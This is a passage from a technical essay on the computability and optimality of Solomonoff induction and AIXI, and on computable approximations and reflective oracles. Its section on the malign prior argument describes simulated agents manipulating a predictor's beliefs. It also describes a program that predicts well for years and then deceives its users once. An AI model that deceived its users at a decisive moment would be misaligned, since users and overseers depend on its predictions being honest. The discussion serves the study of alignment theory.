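| AIXI with a finite lifetime or the revised definition | 0″ | Not settled by these proofs |
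| The same, within a fixed margin of the best | 0′ | Yes |
| AIXI with Hutter's 2005 definition and an infinite lifetime | 0‴ | No, for some universal machines |
| The same, within a fixed margin of the best | 0″ | No, for some universal machines |

The second row shows that a natural improvement can make an ideal harder to compute. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). We could fix this by counting only programs that print for ever, but identifying them is Turing's problem of circle-freeness, which a halting oracle cannot solve. We could instead divide M's probabilities by their sum at each step, which is easier to compute and keeps them limit computable.

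Ties are one of two further difficulties for AIXI. Suppose two actions are worth exactly 0.5 each, and AIXI's rule is to take the first of them in a tie. A program that estimates these values may get 0.4999 and 0.5001 at one stage and the reverse at the next, so its choice may switch for ever. If the values differ, the estimates eventually show which is larger, but no stage can show that they are equal.

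Allowing a margin of error removes this difficulty. If any action within 0.01 of the best is acceptable, the program can keep its current choice until another action's estimate is higher by more than 0.005. The estimates converge, so the program switches only finitely many times and settles on an acceptable action.

The other difficulty comes from Hutter's 2005 definition, which for an infinite lifetime counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, meaning that it produces no more percepts, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. An agent that follows this definition chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter revised the definition to count every reward when it arrives, so the revised agent chooses the first action, and the version with a margin becomes limit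 computable.

They summarise their results as showing that AIXI is not limit computable. Strictly, their proof covers only the 2005 definition with an infinite lifetime, on a universal machine they build for the purpose. For the revised definition, they prove that exact AIXI is uncomputable but can be computed with a 0″ oracle, which leaves open whether it is limit computable. They also prove that, for certain other environments, an exactly optimal agent is not limit computable, because of ties between actions.

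Whether AIXI is the limit of real programs depends on which definition of AIXI is meant. Under the revised definition, a program that keeps updating its choice will settle on an action that is nearly the best by AIXI's estimate. That action may differ from the one AIXI would take, and two actions with almost the same expected reward can lead to very different futures. There is therefore a proof that a powerful enough program would do almost as well as AIXI, by AIXI's own estimate, but not that it would do what AIXI does. The proof also doesn't show how much computing is enough.

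### What the definitions establish

The definitions give an exact standard that people have proved theorems about. The main theorem for prediction is very strong, because it covers every source that a program can imitate and its error bound depends only on the length of that program. There are also arguments for the definitions themselves. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) characterise Solomonoff induction by demands on an agent's outward behaviour, based on rationality, computability, indifference and consistency over time, and extend this approach to AIXI. Someone who rejects the ideal can then ask which of these demands to give up.

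The theorems are weaker for action than for prediction. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to. In 2005 Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike examined the proposed definitions of "optimal" and concluded that no non-trivial optimality result remained that was independent of the choice of prior.

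AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But when we consider all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always takes the same action. This is because, for any two policies that ever behave differently, some environment gives the first more reward than the second.

A more demanding standard is asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent's performance to approach the best possible in every environment. AIXI fails this standard because it stops exploring when it expects exploration to reduce its total reward. Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real, meets one version of the standard, but only by taking actions that may lead into traps. Once in a trap, the agent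 counts as optimal because no action is better than the others.

Hutter illustrates the difficulty with two possible worlds. In one, starting with action A leads to a reward of 0 forever, and starting with action B leads to a reward of 1 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Whichever action an agent takes first, it receives a reward of 0 forever in one of these worlds. A halting oracle would not help, because the agent lacks information about which world it is in.

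### Badly chosen universal machines

AIXI is much more sensitive than a predictor to the choice of universal machine, and two constructions show how far this can go.

The first construction makes AIXI indifferent among all its possible actions. Suppose the agent has a lifetime of 20 rounds and two possible actions in each. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* defines a machine on which every program begins with 20 bits, one for each round. If a round's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program. All 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits have equal weight, so whatever the agent does, the rest of the program is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions. The agent's choices therefore make no difference to what it expects, and every policy is optimal. The machine is artificial, since it has no program of 20 bits or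 fewer and the construction fails for a longer lifetime.

The second construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow any computable policy. It puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. While the agent follows the policy, this environment makes the same predictions as the rest of the mixture, so the agent never sees evidence against it. The agent deviates only if its expected reward from following the policy falls below a threshold, which we can set as low as we like.

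Leike applies this to guessing binary digits for a reward of 1 per correct guess. If the policy gets every third digit right, AIXI with this prior gets only a third of them right, fewer than it would by tossing a coin. By contrast, an agent that cares only about the next reward predicts well, because the threat of a bad future does not affect it.

Requiring that programs for an ordinary universal machine need only a short addition to run on the new one does not rule out the dogmatic prior. If the threshold is 1/1,000, ten extra bits are enough to run them. Requiring short translations in both directions limits how much a machine can favour strange environments, but only relative to a reference machine, which we would still have to choose. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by looking for a stable average over all universal machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, but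 found that none exists.

The same problem affects a well-known measure of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent's score is the sum of its expected discounted rewards in all computable environments, each multiplied by that environment's weight. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction if the score and the agent use the same universal machine. If they use different machines, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. So the score can rank agents only after someone chooses a machine, and another choice may reverse the ranking. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard.

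In his essay on criticisms of AIXI, Wyeth finds this result natural and does not think it undermines the theory. A concept may be simple in one language and complicated in another, so choosing a universal machine gives the agent some knowledge or prejudice. An agent that believes exploration is too dangerous is right, by its own beliefs, not to explore, and Wyeth doubts that any general agent could do better. He adds that AIXI learns from whatever history it receives, so we could correct its mistakes by giving it a history in which someone took the actions it avoids and nothing terrible happened.

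Wyeth is right that no agent can be safe from traps and also certain to find every reward. His remedy for the dogmatic prior would work, but it requires a teacher who already knows which of the agent's beliefs are wrong. The agent's success would then depend partly on the teacher, whereas Hutter hoped for an agent that would succeed without one. Wyeth's reply also leaves the Legg–Hutter score without a neutral choice of machine, although he thinks more may be discovered about which machines are natural.

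### A world that contains a halting oracle

Solomonoff's prior is a mixture of programs, and no program behaves like a halting oracle. The computer engineer Wei Dai considered this a serious gap because our universe may not be computable. He debated the point with Yudkowsky on a mailing list (Dai, 2009, *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*).

Yudkowsky replied that the prior is meant to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, and does not assume that the universe is computable. If a person reasons computably, even about an uncomputable universe, the mixture includes a program that reasons the same way. This guarantee comes from the first step in proving the convergence theorem. If a predictor has a 1,000-bit program, M gives every string at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the probability that the predictor gives it, whatever produced the string. M's log loss therefore never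 exceeds the predictor's by more than 1,000 bits.

The prior even predicts a halting oracle's answers fairly well. Suppose the oracle outputs whether each of the first million programs in a list ever stops. If we know how many of them stop, we can work out all the answers by running the programs in parallel until that many have stopped. The number takes only 20 bits to write down, so a short program that contains it can print all million answers. M therefore makes at most about 20 wrong guesses plus a constant. The bound rises by about one each time the list doubles in length, so the errors may never end, but they become very rare.

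The first of Dai's several counterexamples uses the Busy Beaver numbers, which grow faster than any computable function. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-bit program takes before it stops. The sequence consists of BB(1) 1s and then a 0, BB(2) 1s and a 0, BB(4) 1s and a 0, and so on, with n doubling each time. Late in one of these runs of 1s, M gives almost all its weight to programs that will print 1s for ever, because any short program that was going to print a 0 would already have done so. M therefore assigns almost no probability to there ever being another 0, although infinitely many are still to come. A mathematician who had recognised the pattern would assign a higher probability.

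This does not contradict Yudkowsky's inequality, which compares M with predictors that give a probability for each next digit. A computable predictor that always kept a reasonable probability of another 0 would have to expect it by some computable date. The Busy Beaver numbers exceed every such date, so this predictor would be wrong repeatedly and its log loss would be enormous. The mathematician avoids this by believing that another 0 will come but having no computable estimate of when.

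In Dai's next example, a being with a hypercomputer simulates a predictor based on M and always makes the next digit the opposite of its guess, so the predictor is never right. A program that always guesses 0 is right whenever the predictor guesses 1, which happens infinitely often, so its lead grows without limit. Yudkowsky answered that log loss is the better measure. M's probabilities would approach one half, so M would lose only finitely more than someone who treated each digit as a fair coin. He also objected that any method looks bad against an adversary that can simulate it perfectly, and asked for a more natural case.

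Dai turned the Busy Beaver sequence into a betting game. In each round, a bet on 0 pays 1 if the digit is 0 and nothing otherwise, while a bet on 1 always pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A person who understands the sequence can prove that always betting on 1 is best after the first few rounds. An agent that uses M bets on 0 whenever M gives 0 a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which happens at rounds with a short description, such as twice the length of the previous run. Late in the sequence, the 0 never comes at such a round, so the agent forgoes 2⁻¹⁰⁰ infinitely many times.

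The game has no adversary and the inequality still holds, but a lower log loss does not guarantee better bets. A predictor that gave 0 a probability of 2⁻¹⁰¹ in every round would bet correctly, even though its log loss over such long runs of 1s would be far greater than M's. The agent's losses are tiny compared with the length of the runs, but Dai anticipated this objection with a slower-growing sequence that has the same effect. His example shows that Yudkowsky's guarantee does not extend to every decision in an uncomputable world.

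It is less clear what should replace Solomonoff's prior. Dai himself argued that no definable prior can be truly universal. For any prior P, consider the first object to which P gives a probability below some extremely small number with a short name. That description of the object is short, so a universal prior should give it a higher probability. If we added halting oracles to the mixture, the new prior would therefore have gaps of its own one level higher. In the same discussion, Abram Demski pointed out that some uncomputable priors do dominate Solomonoff's. His example, which comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, is not limit computable, so one can argue that Solomonoff's prior is the best that real programs can approach.

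Even if a real halting oracle existed, it would be unclear how anyone could recognise it. An ordinary program could answer any finite list of questions correctly from a stored table. Another program could imitate the oracle by answering "stops" only if it finds a proof, in some formal system and within an enormous length limit, that the program it is asked about stops. If we knew the system, we could write a program that searches all proofs up to that limit and stops only if none of them proves that it stops. If the system is sound, our program does stop, and the imitation gets it wrong. But we would have to guess the system, and our program would take too long to finish for us to confirm the mistake.

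Therefore, no finite test can distinguish a true halting oracle from a powerful enough ordinary program. A person who becomes convinced that a device is a true oracle has concluded more than the evidence requires. An agent with Solomonoff's prior could never reach that conclusion, but it could treat the device as a very powerful program and rely on its answers much as that person would.

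## What an uncomputable ideal says about programs that can run

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are uncomputable, so any real predictor or agent modelled on them is a different program, and a theorem about the ideal does not automatically apply to it. The commenter who wrongly called proofs about AIXI contradictory was right that even a result about one approximation needs a further proof before it applies to another.

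An approximation can be as close to the ideal as we like and still lack a property that the ideal has. The numbers 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on are all less than 1, but their limit is 1. Similarly, Solomonoff's prior M gives some weight to every computable sequence, but no computable approximation does, however good.

To apply a conclusion about the ideal to a program that can run, we need to know in what sense the program approaches the ideal, whether the conclusion still holds given errors of that kind, and how large the errors are with the computing power we have. For AIXI, Leike and Hutter's proof establishes in what sense a program can approach the ideal, but not how large the errors are.

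Wyeth defends AIXI as a "limit point" for programs with limited computing power. He doubts that the particular way a system copes with this constraint will matter much for understanding early superintelligent systems, except perhaps when they build their own successors. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, likewise treat AIXI as a principle that defines the best behaviour with unlimited computing power and so helps people design real agents.

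This defence works best for difficulties that come from missing information, as in Hutter's two worlds where the first action decides every later reward. More computing power would not help there, so real agents have the same problem as AIXI. The defence is weaker when a conclusion depends on the ideal searching through everything with unlimited computation. Wyeth himself grants that how AIXI is approximated can matter.

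### Two defences of Solomonoff's prior that conflict

Philosophers raise two standard problems for Solomonoff induction as a theory of rational belief. Its prior M depends on the choice of universal machine, and no program can compute M. Defenders answer that different versions of M almost surely come to agree as data accumulate, and that programs can approximate M. Each answer is reasonable alone, but together they create a dilemma, because computable approximations of M need not come to agree.

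1. Let A be an approximation of M, a program that gives a probability for each next digit.
2. We build a sequence by running A on the digits so far and always choosing a digit to which A gives a probability of at most one half. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this construction in 1963. The sequence is computable because A is.
3. A gives the first n digits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero.
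4. Another approximation, B, has a blind spot of its own, but it may give A's sequence some positive probability, such as 1/1,000.
5. On A's sequence, B loses at most about 10 bits in total, so its predictions approach certainty. A never gives the right digit a probability above one half, and more data will not bring the two together.

In 2018, Nielsen and Stewart proved more generally that if one prior gives a positive probability to an event that another rules out, it must also give a positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they learn from the same evidence. A defender can therefore guarantee agreement only by keeping M itself, which nobody can use. With a usable method, the choice of universal machine or approximation may influence predictions for ever.

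A physical system can apparently only represent and act on a computable prior. A defender could reply that M is still her real prior and the approximations are only tools for working out what it implies, but it is hard to see what would make this true of such a system.

For any fixed set of data, two approximations of the same M converge as both get more computing time. The dilemma, however, concerns a fixed program and growing data. A computable rule for adding time as data arrive does not avoid it, because the rule and the original program together form one larger program with its own blind spot.

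The most promising reply is to make a weaker claim. Suppose one predictor mixes all programs of up to 1,000 bits that take at most a million steps per digit, and another allows two million. Both will learn any sequence that a program within the smaller limits generates, so they will agree about it. This assumes that the source takes little computation, whereas M was supposed to require only that it be computable. Someone who wants good predictions can accept that assumption. Needing it is a serious loss for anyone who hoped for an objective prior, although subjective Bayesians, who think that every prior reflects personal assumptions, never expected one.

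### Legg's theorem on simple predictors

Putnam's construction shows that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence it fails to predict. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) works out how simple such a sequence can be. Legg counts a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. His main theorem is that a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must itself be at least about n bits long.

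Suppose a predictor's shortest program has 500 bits. A program that runs this predictor and prints the opposite of each guess needs those 500 bits plus a fixed number for the reversal, say 100. The predictor is wrong about every digit of the resulting sequence, so it cannot learn all sequences with programs of up to 600 bits. By the same reasoning, a predictor that learns all sequences with programs of up to a million bits must itself have a program of at least 999,900 bits.

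Legg also proves that a predictor of little more than n bits is enough. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print for ever. A predictor with h built in can run all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough digits, then follow one that agrees with the data. Eventually only the endless programs are left, and its guesses are right from then on. But no program can calculate h for every n. If one could, the predictor would need only that program and n, which takes about 20 bits to write down when n is a million. The main theorem rules out a predictor that short.

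Solomonoff induction has a short definition and still learns every computable sequence. The theorem does not apply to it because it is not a program. Any sequence it fails to learn, such as one made with Dai's hypercomputer, is uncomputable.

A large pretrained language model is a program, so it fails to predict some computable sequence. The theorem still allows it to learn a great deal, because training has filled its billions of parameters with information and made it far from simple. Length alone doesn't make a program a good predictor, since a file of random bits can be as long as a trained network and predict nothing. Experiments are needed to find out how well these models predict the text and images people care about.

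The sequences that require a long predictor are extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose n-th digit some program can produce within 2ⁿ steps, apart from a finite number of early digits. After n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts the next digit using the first program that matches the digits so far. By the hundredth digit, this search takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, so nobody could use the predictor.

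The difficulty takes a more practical form if we also limit the predictor's time. Reversing a guess takes hardly any longer than making it, so the sequence that a fast predictor always gets wrong is itself fast to compute.

Legg's last theorem limits what anyone can prove about real predictors. Suppose we could prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to n bits. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found one like this, and print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, but the main theorem shows that no such predictor has a short description. So above some value of n, which Legg puts at around 1,000 for reasonable formal systems, these predictors exist but we can't prove that any particular program is one.

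He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The theorem rules out only proofs that a predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity. Weaker guarantees can still be proved, such as his own result about sequences computable within 2ⁿ steps.

### AIXItl and what it costs

Hutter asked in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) whether a computable agent could do at least as well as every program within given limits of length and time. He gave a full construction of such an agent in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

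The obvious way to turn the ideal into a program that can run is to mix only environments that are quick to compute and then plan by exhaustive search. The resulting agent would outplay any brute-force chess program that takes a given time per move, if it could run longer by an enormous factor. Hutter calls it practically useless, because a brute-force chess program with a reasonable amount of time plays very badly.

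Hutter's better design, AIXItl, compares programs regardless of how they choose their actions. The letters t and l stand for limits on time and length.

1. In every round, each candidate program outputs an action and a rating, which is the future reward it claims to expect.
2. Before the first round, AIXItl checks every string of a fixed length to see whether it is a proof that some program never overrates itself, as measured by AIXI's mixture of environments. It keeps the programs with such proofs and discards those longer than l bits.
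3. In each round it runs every remaining program for t steps. A program that has not answered by then gets a rating of 0.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest rating.

Each round takes time proportional to 2ˡ × t. If l is 333 bits, less than 42 characters of text, 2ˡ is already more than 10¹⁰⁰. That is Yudkowsky's guess at the total number of computations a civilisation could perform in our universe. Checking the proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program normally has to be longer than the program.

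Hutter proves that AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. AIXItl can still act worse than one of these programs, because a rating can be lower than the action's true value. Suppose one program's action is worth 0.9 but its highest justifiable rating is 0.2, while another's action is worth 0.4 and is rated 0.3. AIXItl takes the second action, even though it is worth less. As the limits grow, the best provable rating approaches the true value of AIXI's own choice. This theorem connects a computable agent with the ideal, but it does not show that the connection is close at any size we could build.

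### An approximation that ran

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, the first practical program to approximate AIXI directly. AIXI's search through possible futures would take far too long, so the agent samples futures and spends more time on the promising ones, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. AIXI's mixture of all programs is uncomputable, so the agent instead uses a mixture of prediction suffix trees, simple models that predict the next bit from a limited number of the bits just before it. Even with a limit of five bits there are 458,330 possible trees, but an algorithm called context tree weighting can add up their predictions without listing them.

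The convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction extends to any such mixture with almost the same proof, but what it guarantees depends on which models are in the mixture. Each model gets a penalty for its low starting weight plus a penalty for how badly it fits the true environment, and the mixture's expected total squared error is at most the smallest of these sums. If the mixture includes the true environment with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, this error never exceeds about 35. If even the best model misfits by 0.01 per round, the bound passes 10,000 after a million rounds and keeps growing.

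The smaller mixture can miss simple patterns. One example is the sequence with a 1 at every square-numbered position (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and 0s elsewhere. A short program prints it, so Solomonoff induction soon learns it. A suffix tree limited to the last 20 digits does not. After position 121, every 1 follows at least twenty 0s, but so do more and more of the 0s. The last 20 digits are the same in both cases, so the tree never learns to predict the 1s.

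Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small problems, including mazes, noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only part of the board. They called the results encouraging. A shorter account, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), claims that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". The square numbers are a reason to doubt that this holds in general.

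The experiments are now of historical interest. In 2015 two of the same researchers, Joel Veness and David Silver, contributed to a paper in *Nature* on a neural network that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen image. The network was model-free, meaning that it learned the value of each action directly instead of predicting the environment and planning ahead, so it was not an approximation of AIXI.

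Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define an ideal agent of this type, called AIQI. It predicts its own future reward for each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally chooses at random. They prove that, with suitable settings, its performance in the long run comes within any chosen margin of the best possible. The proof requires AIQI's mixture of predictors to include the correct one for its own future rewards. To meet this condition, they use a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that use that same oracle. They also tested a computable approximation, but a program cannot use such an oracle, so the theorem does not automatically cover it.

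### The malign prior argument

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that Solomonoff's prior may be "malign", and people have disagreed ever since about whether he is right and whether the conclusion would apply to real systems. In the version given in Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), many of the programs in M contain agents with preferences, and these agents will try to influence M and will succeed.

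1. M weighs a program by its length and ignores how long it runs. A short program can therefore have a large weight even if it simulates a whole universe for billions of years.
2. Intelligent beings may evolve in such a universe and work out that agents elsewhere use M to make important decisions.
3. They could simulate one of these agents and reproduce the data that it receives.
4. A program that simulates their universe and prints this data fits everything the agent has seen so far, so M does not discard it.
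5. At an important moment, the beings change the data. If programs like this outweigh the honest ones, M predicts whatever the beings choose.

Wyeth, who had been sceptical, calls the universe of the agent using M "Predictoria" and that of the manipulators "Adversaria". The argument depends on the lengths of two programs, which nobody knows. The honest program locates the agent's data in Predictoria, and the dishonest one locates the copy in Adversaria. Suppose the laws and starting conditions of each universe take 500 bits to write down, and the honest program needs another 300 to locate the data. If the dishonest program needs only 250 to locate the copy, it has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as much weight. If it needs 350, the honest program has that advantage instead.

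Dai suggested that Adversaria could run a trillion simulations of Predictoria, which would together outweigh the original. Wyeth denies that this would multiply their total weight by a trillion, because picking out one simulation takes about 40 bits, which reduces the weight of each by a factor of about a trillion.

At first Wyeth rejected the whole argument. He objected that nobody had proved any of it, and thought that if M gave weight to a simulation, we should too. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he partly gave way after talking to other researchers at a conference. He was persuaded by the point that M does not assume it runs on a computer inside the universe it predicts. Under M, the data might come from the middle of a star, so a program needs extra bits to pick out a robot's sensors. The inhabitants of Adversaria would simulate only decision makers,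 so their program needs few of those bits. We know that anything reasoning about our universe is part of it. Because M lacks this information, it may give simulations more weight than we should.

Wyeth still sees many obstacles. Adversaria would have to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because a late date takes more bits to specify. Its inhabitants would need a lot of spare computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. They might also have to coordinate with rival manipulators, who could be hard to predict. Every important moment that passes without interference counts against them, although Dai thinks they could keep their weight by restarting from an untouched simulation. Wyeth guesses that M is probably not malign in practice. He adds that any robot would have to use an approximation, and the argument may or may not apply to it.

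The first step is the least likely to carry over to real predictors, because they cannot ignore running time. If a predictor stops every program after a fixed number of steps, a universe that needs billions of years to produce intelligent life will probably not get that far. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist makes the related objection that the manipulators have to understand the prior well enough to control it, with less computing power than it takes to use the prior. One reply in the comments is that such gaps in computing power are very common, since algorithms for the same problem vary enormously in efficiency. The manipulators would have to use a more efficient method than the predictor that contains them. That might be possible, but the original argument about M does not prove it.

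A commenter on Wyeth's post defended a predictor that mixes all programs up to some length and running time. Solomonoff induction's bound on log loss also holds for this predictor against any competitor within the same limits. Another commenter answered that this does not exclude a program with aims of its own, which could predict well for years and then deceive its users once. Against a 1,000-bit competitor, the bound allows 1,000 bits of extra loss, and giving the truth a probability of only 1/1,000 at one decisive moment adds only about 10 bits. A limit on total error therefore cannot rule out one disastrous error. This argument does not establish whether a real search would find such a deceptive program.

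In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi contends that the argument for malignity doesn't need Solomonoff induction and that a more general argument can replace it. If he is right, avoiding the Solomonoff prior would not be enough to avoid the danger. But anyone who applies the general argument to a real system has to show that the system reasons the way the argument assumes.

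### Ideals with the limits built in

Theorists can also include limited computing power in the definition of the ideal. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian did this in 1995 with bounded optimality. AIXI's definition picks the best action, whereas theirs picks the best program for a particular computer:

best program = arg max(p) V(p, C, E), over all programs p that computer C can run,

where V is the average score that p achieves when C runs it in the environments E.

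One example is a machine that sorts post and must put each letter into a bin within one second. On the machine's computer, a quick method takes 0.1 seconds and gets 80 per cent of letters right, a careful one takes 0.8 seconds and gets 95 per cent, and a very careful one takes 2 seconds and gets 99 per cent. The best program for this computer uses the careful method. On a computer three times as fast, the very careful method finishes in time and is the best choice. Under an ideal that ignored computing time, the very careful method would be best on both computers.

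Under this definition, the ideal is a program that the computer can run, so no results need to be transferred from an uncomputable ideal to a runnable program. A computer with a fixed memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them achieves the highest score. However, the designer still has to specify the environments and the score, and the definition gives no method for finding the best program. Comparing all the programs could take far more computing power than the best one would use.

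Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a computer faster by some fixed factor, it does as well on sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original computer. This makes it possible to build good programs from parts. For example, a program that does not know its deadline can run a method for 1 second, restart it for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and keep the latest finished answer. If the deadline comes after 14.9 seconds, it has the answer from the 4-second run. On a computer four times as fast, it would have completed a run equal to 16 seconds on the original, which is as good as knowing the deadline in advance if longer runs give better answers.

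Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, is an algorithm for handling uncertainty about mathematics. Each day it gives every mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. The price is for an imaginary share that pays 1 if the statement is true. Imaginary traders, each a program that runs in polynomial time, buy and sell these shares. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. Each day the algorithm takes some of the traders from a list, restricts their budgets and searches for prices at which their combined trades can make almost no profit, whichever statements turn out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no such trader can exploit this market.

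This gives sensible probabilities to a reasoner that has not yet worked everything out. If no fast trader can find a pattern in distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches one tenth for digits that nobody has calculated yet. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, their prices approach 1, even if the proofs take much longer to find.

The market can also handle statements designed to defeat it. Suppose each statement in a series is true exactly when its own price on a certain day is below one half. The prices of these statements approach one half. They do not show which statements are true, but no trader can exploit this for unlimited profit, because the rules require each trader to change its orders gradually as prices change. Preventing unlimited profit is a weaker standard than being right about everything, which is why a computable algorithm can meet it.

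Logical induction is computable but far too slow to use. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long its prices take to become reliable. Wyeth is enthusiastic about it but not yet willing to give up Solomonoff induction for it, because he is not convinced it will last. Any program fast enough to run in its place would again be an approximation, and would need its own proof that traders cannot exploit it.

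## Oracles that answer questions about the agents using them

Solomonoff induction is guaranteed to learn any source that a program can simulate, and AIXI's guarantees have the same limit. But AIXI itself is not a program. If two AIXIs share a world, each is part of the other's environment. In general no program can simulate such an environment, so neither agent gives any weight to the world it is in. More computing power does not help, because the other agent gets it too. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering questions about machines that use the same oracle, so agents that share one can treat each other as ordinary parts of the world.

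### An agent outside its own hypotheses

Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats a common comparison between AIXI and a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating them. Formally, the problem is that AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any environment it considers. A history that includes those actions therefore comes from outside its hypotheses, and the usual theorems about learning do not apply to that history.

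An obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. It treats the whole history of alternating actions and percepts as one sequence and predicts it with Solomonoff's prior. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach would fail.

Wyeth and Hutter consider a simple environment in which each percept copies the action before it. If the agent's actions are 0, 1, 1, the history is 00 11 11. A person would soon notice the pattern, and so would ordinary AIXI, because a short program can copy actions. But there is a sequence of actions on which joint AIXI never becomes confident of the pattern, because the probability it assigns to the next percept matching the action keeps dropping below some fixed level less than 1.

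The missing probability belongs to programs that stop producing output. If we rescale the predictions so that they add up to 1, joint AIXI learns this environment and every other deterministic environment that a program can produce. Nobody has settled whether it also learns random ones. The failure also requires an uncomputable sequence of actions chosen to cause it, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. Wyeth and Hutter have therefore shown that joint AIXI lacks a guarantee, but they haven't shown that it would behave badly.

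### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had already met this difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and always choose the best reply to their beliefs about one another. They proved that these players learn to predict one another if each gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition known as a grain of truth. Their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing strategy alone.

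The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes a best reply for any player who considers every strategy in the class possible. If a player's best reply were outside the class, the other players would already have ruled it out.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round, or until the opponent defects if that happens sooner, and then defects for ever. A player who expects the opponent to use one of these strategies should cooperate until the opponent seems about to defect, and then defect for ever. That reply is also in the class, so the condition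 holds.

If we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the class. We could add that reply, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why this may never end. The opponent then has another strategy to consider, which may change its own best reply, and we would have to add that too. We need a class that already contains the best replies to the strategies in it.

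### What a reflective oracle answers

A query to a reflective oracle consists of a machine M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may toss coins, and it may query the same oracle while it runs. Fallenstein and colleagues impose two conditions for every machine that is sure to finish with a 0 or a 1:

- if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes;
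- if M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers no.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of answering yes. It draws each answer independently, even when a machine repeats a query.

The liar machine shows why the oracle needs this freedom. It queries the oracle about its own output, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. Suppose it queries whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes.

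1. The machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.
2. If x is less than one half, 1 − x is more than one half. The oracle must then always answer yes, which makes x equal to 1, a contradiction.
3. If x is more than one half, 1 − x is less than one half. The oracle must then always answer no, which makes x equal to 0, another contradiction.
4. So x is exactly one half. The machine then outputs 1 with probability one half, and the conditions allow a random answer.

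The threshold determines the probability that the oracle answers yes. If the machine asks about 0.3 instead of 0.5, then by the same reasoning the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.7.

In other cases, more than one answer meets the conditions. Suppose the machine asks the original question but outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, so that it does what the oracle predicts. An oracle that always answers yes or always answers no is then right, and one that answers yes half the time also meets the conditions. There are therefore many reflective oracles, and they can give different answers about what the same machine will do.

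### Why such an oracle exists

Some descriptions of oracles contradict themselves, so the definition needs a proof that something satisfies it. For the machine that does the opposite, we can draw the proof as a graph of the probability that the conditions require against x, the probability that the oracle answers yes. The required value is 1 when x is below one half and 0 when x is above it. At one half every value is allowed, so a vertical line joins the two levels. The oracle is consistent where the graph meets the diagonal, and the vertical line crosses it at one half. If the oracle could not answer at random, the graph would have no vertical line and would jump from above the diagonal to below it without touching it.

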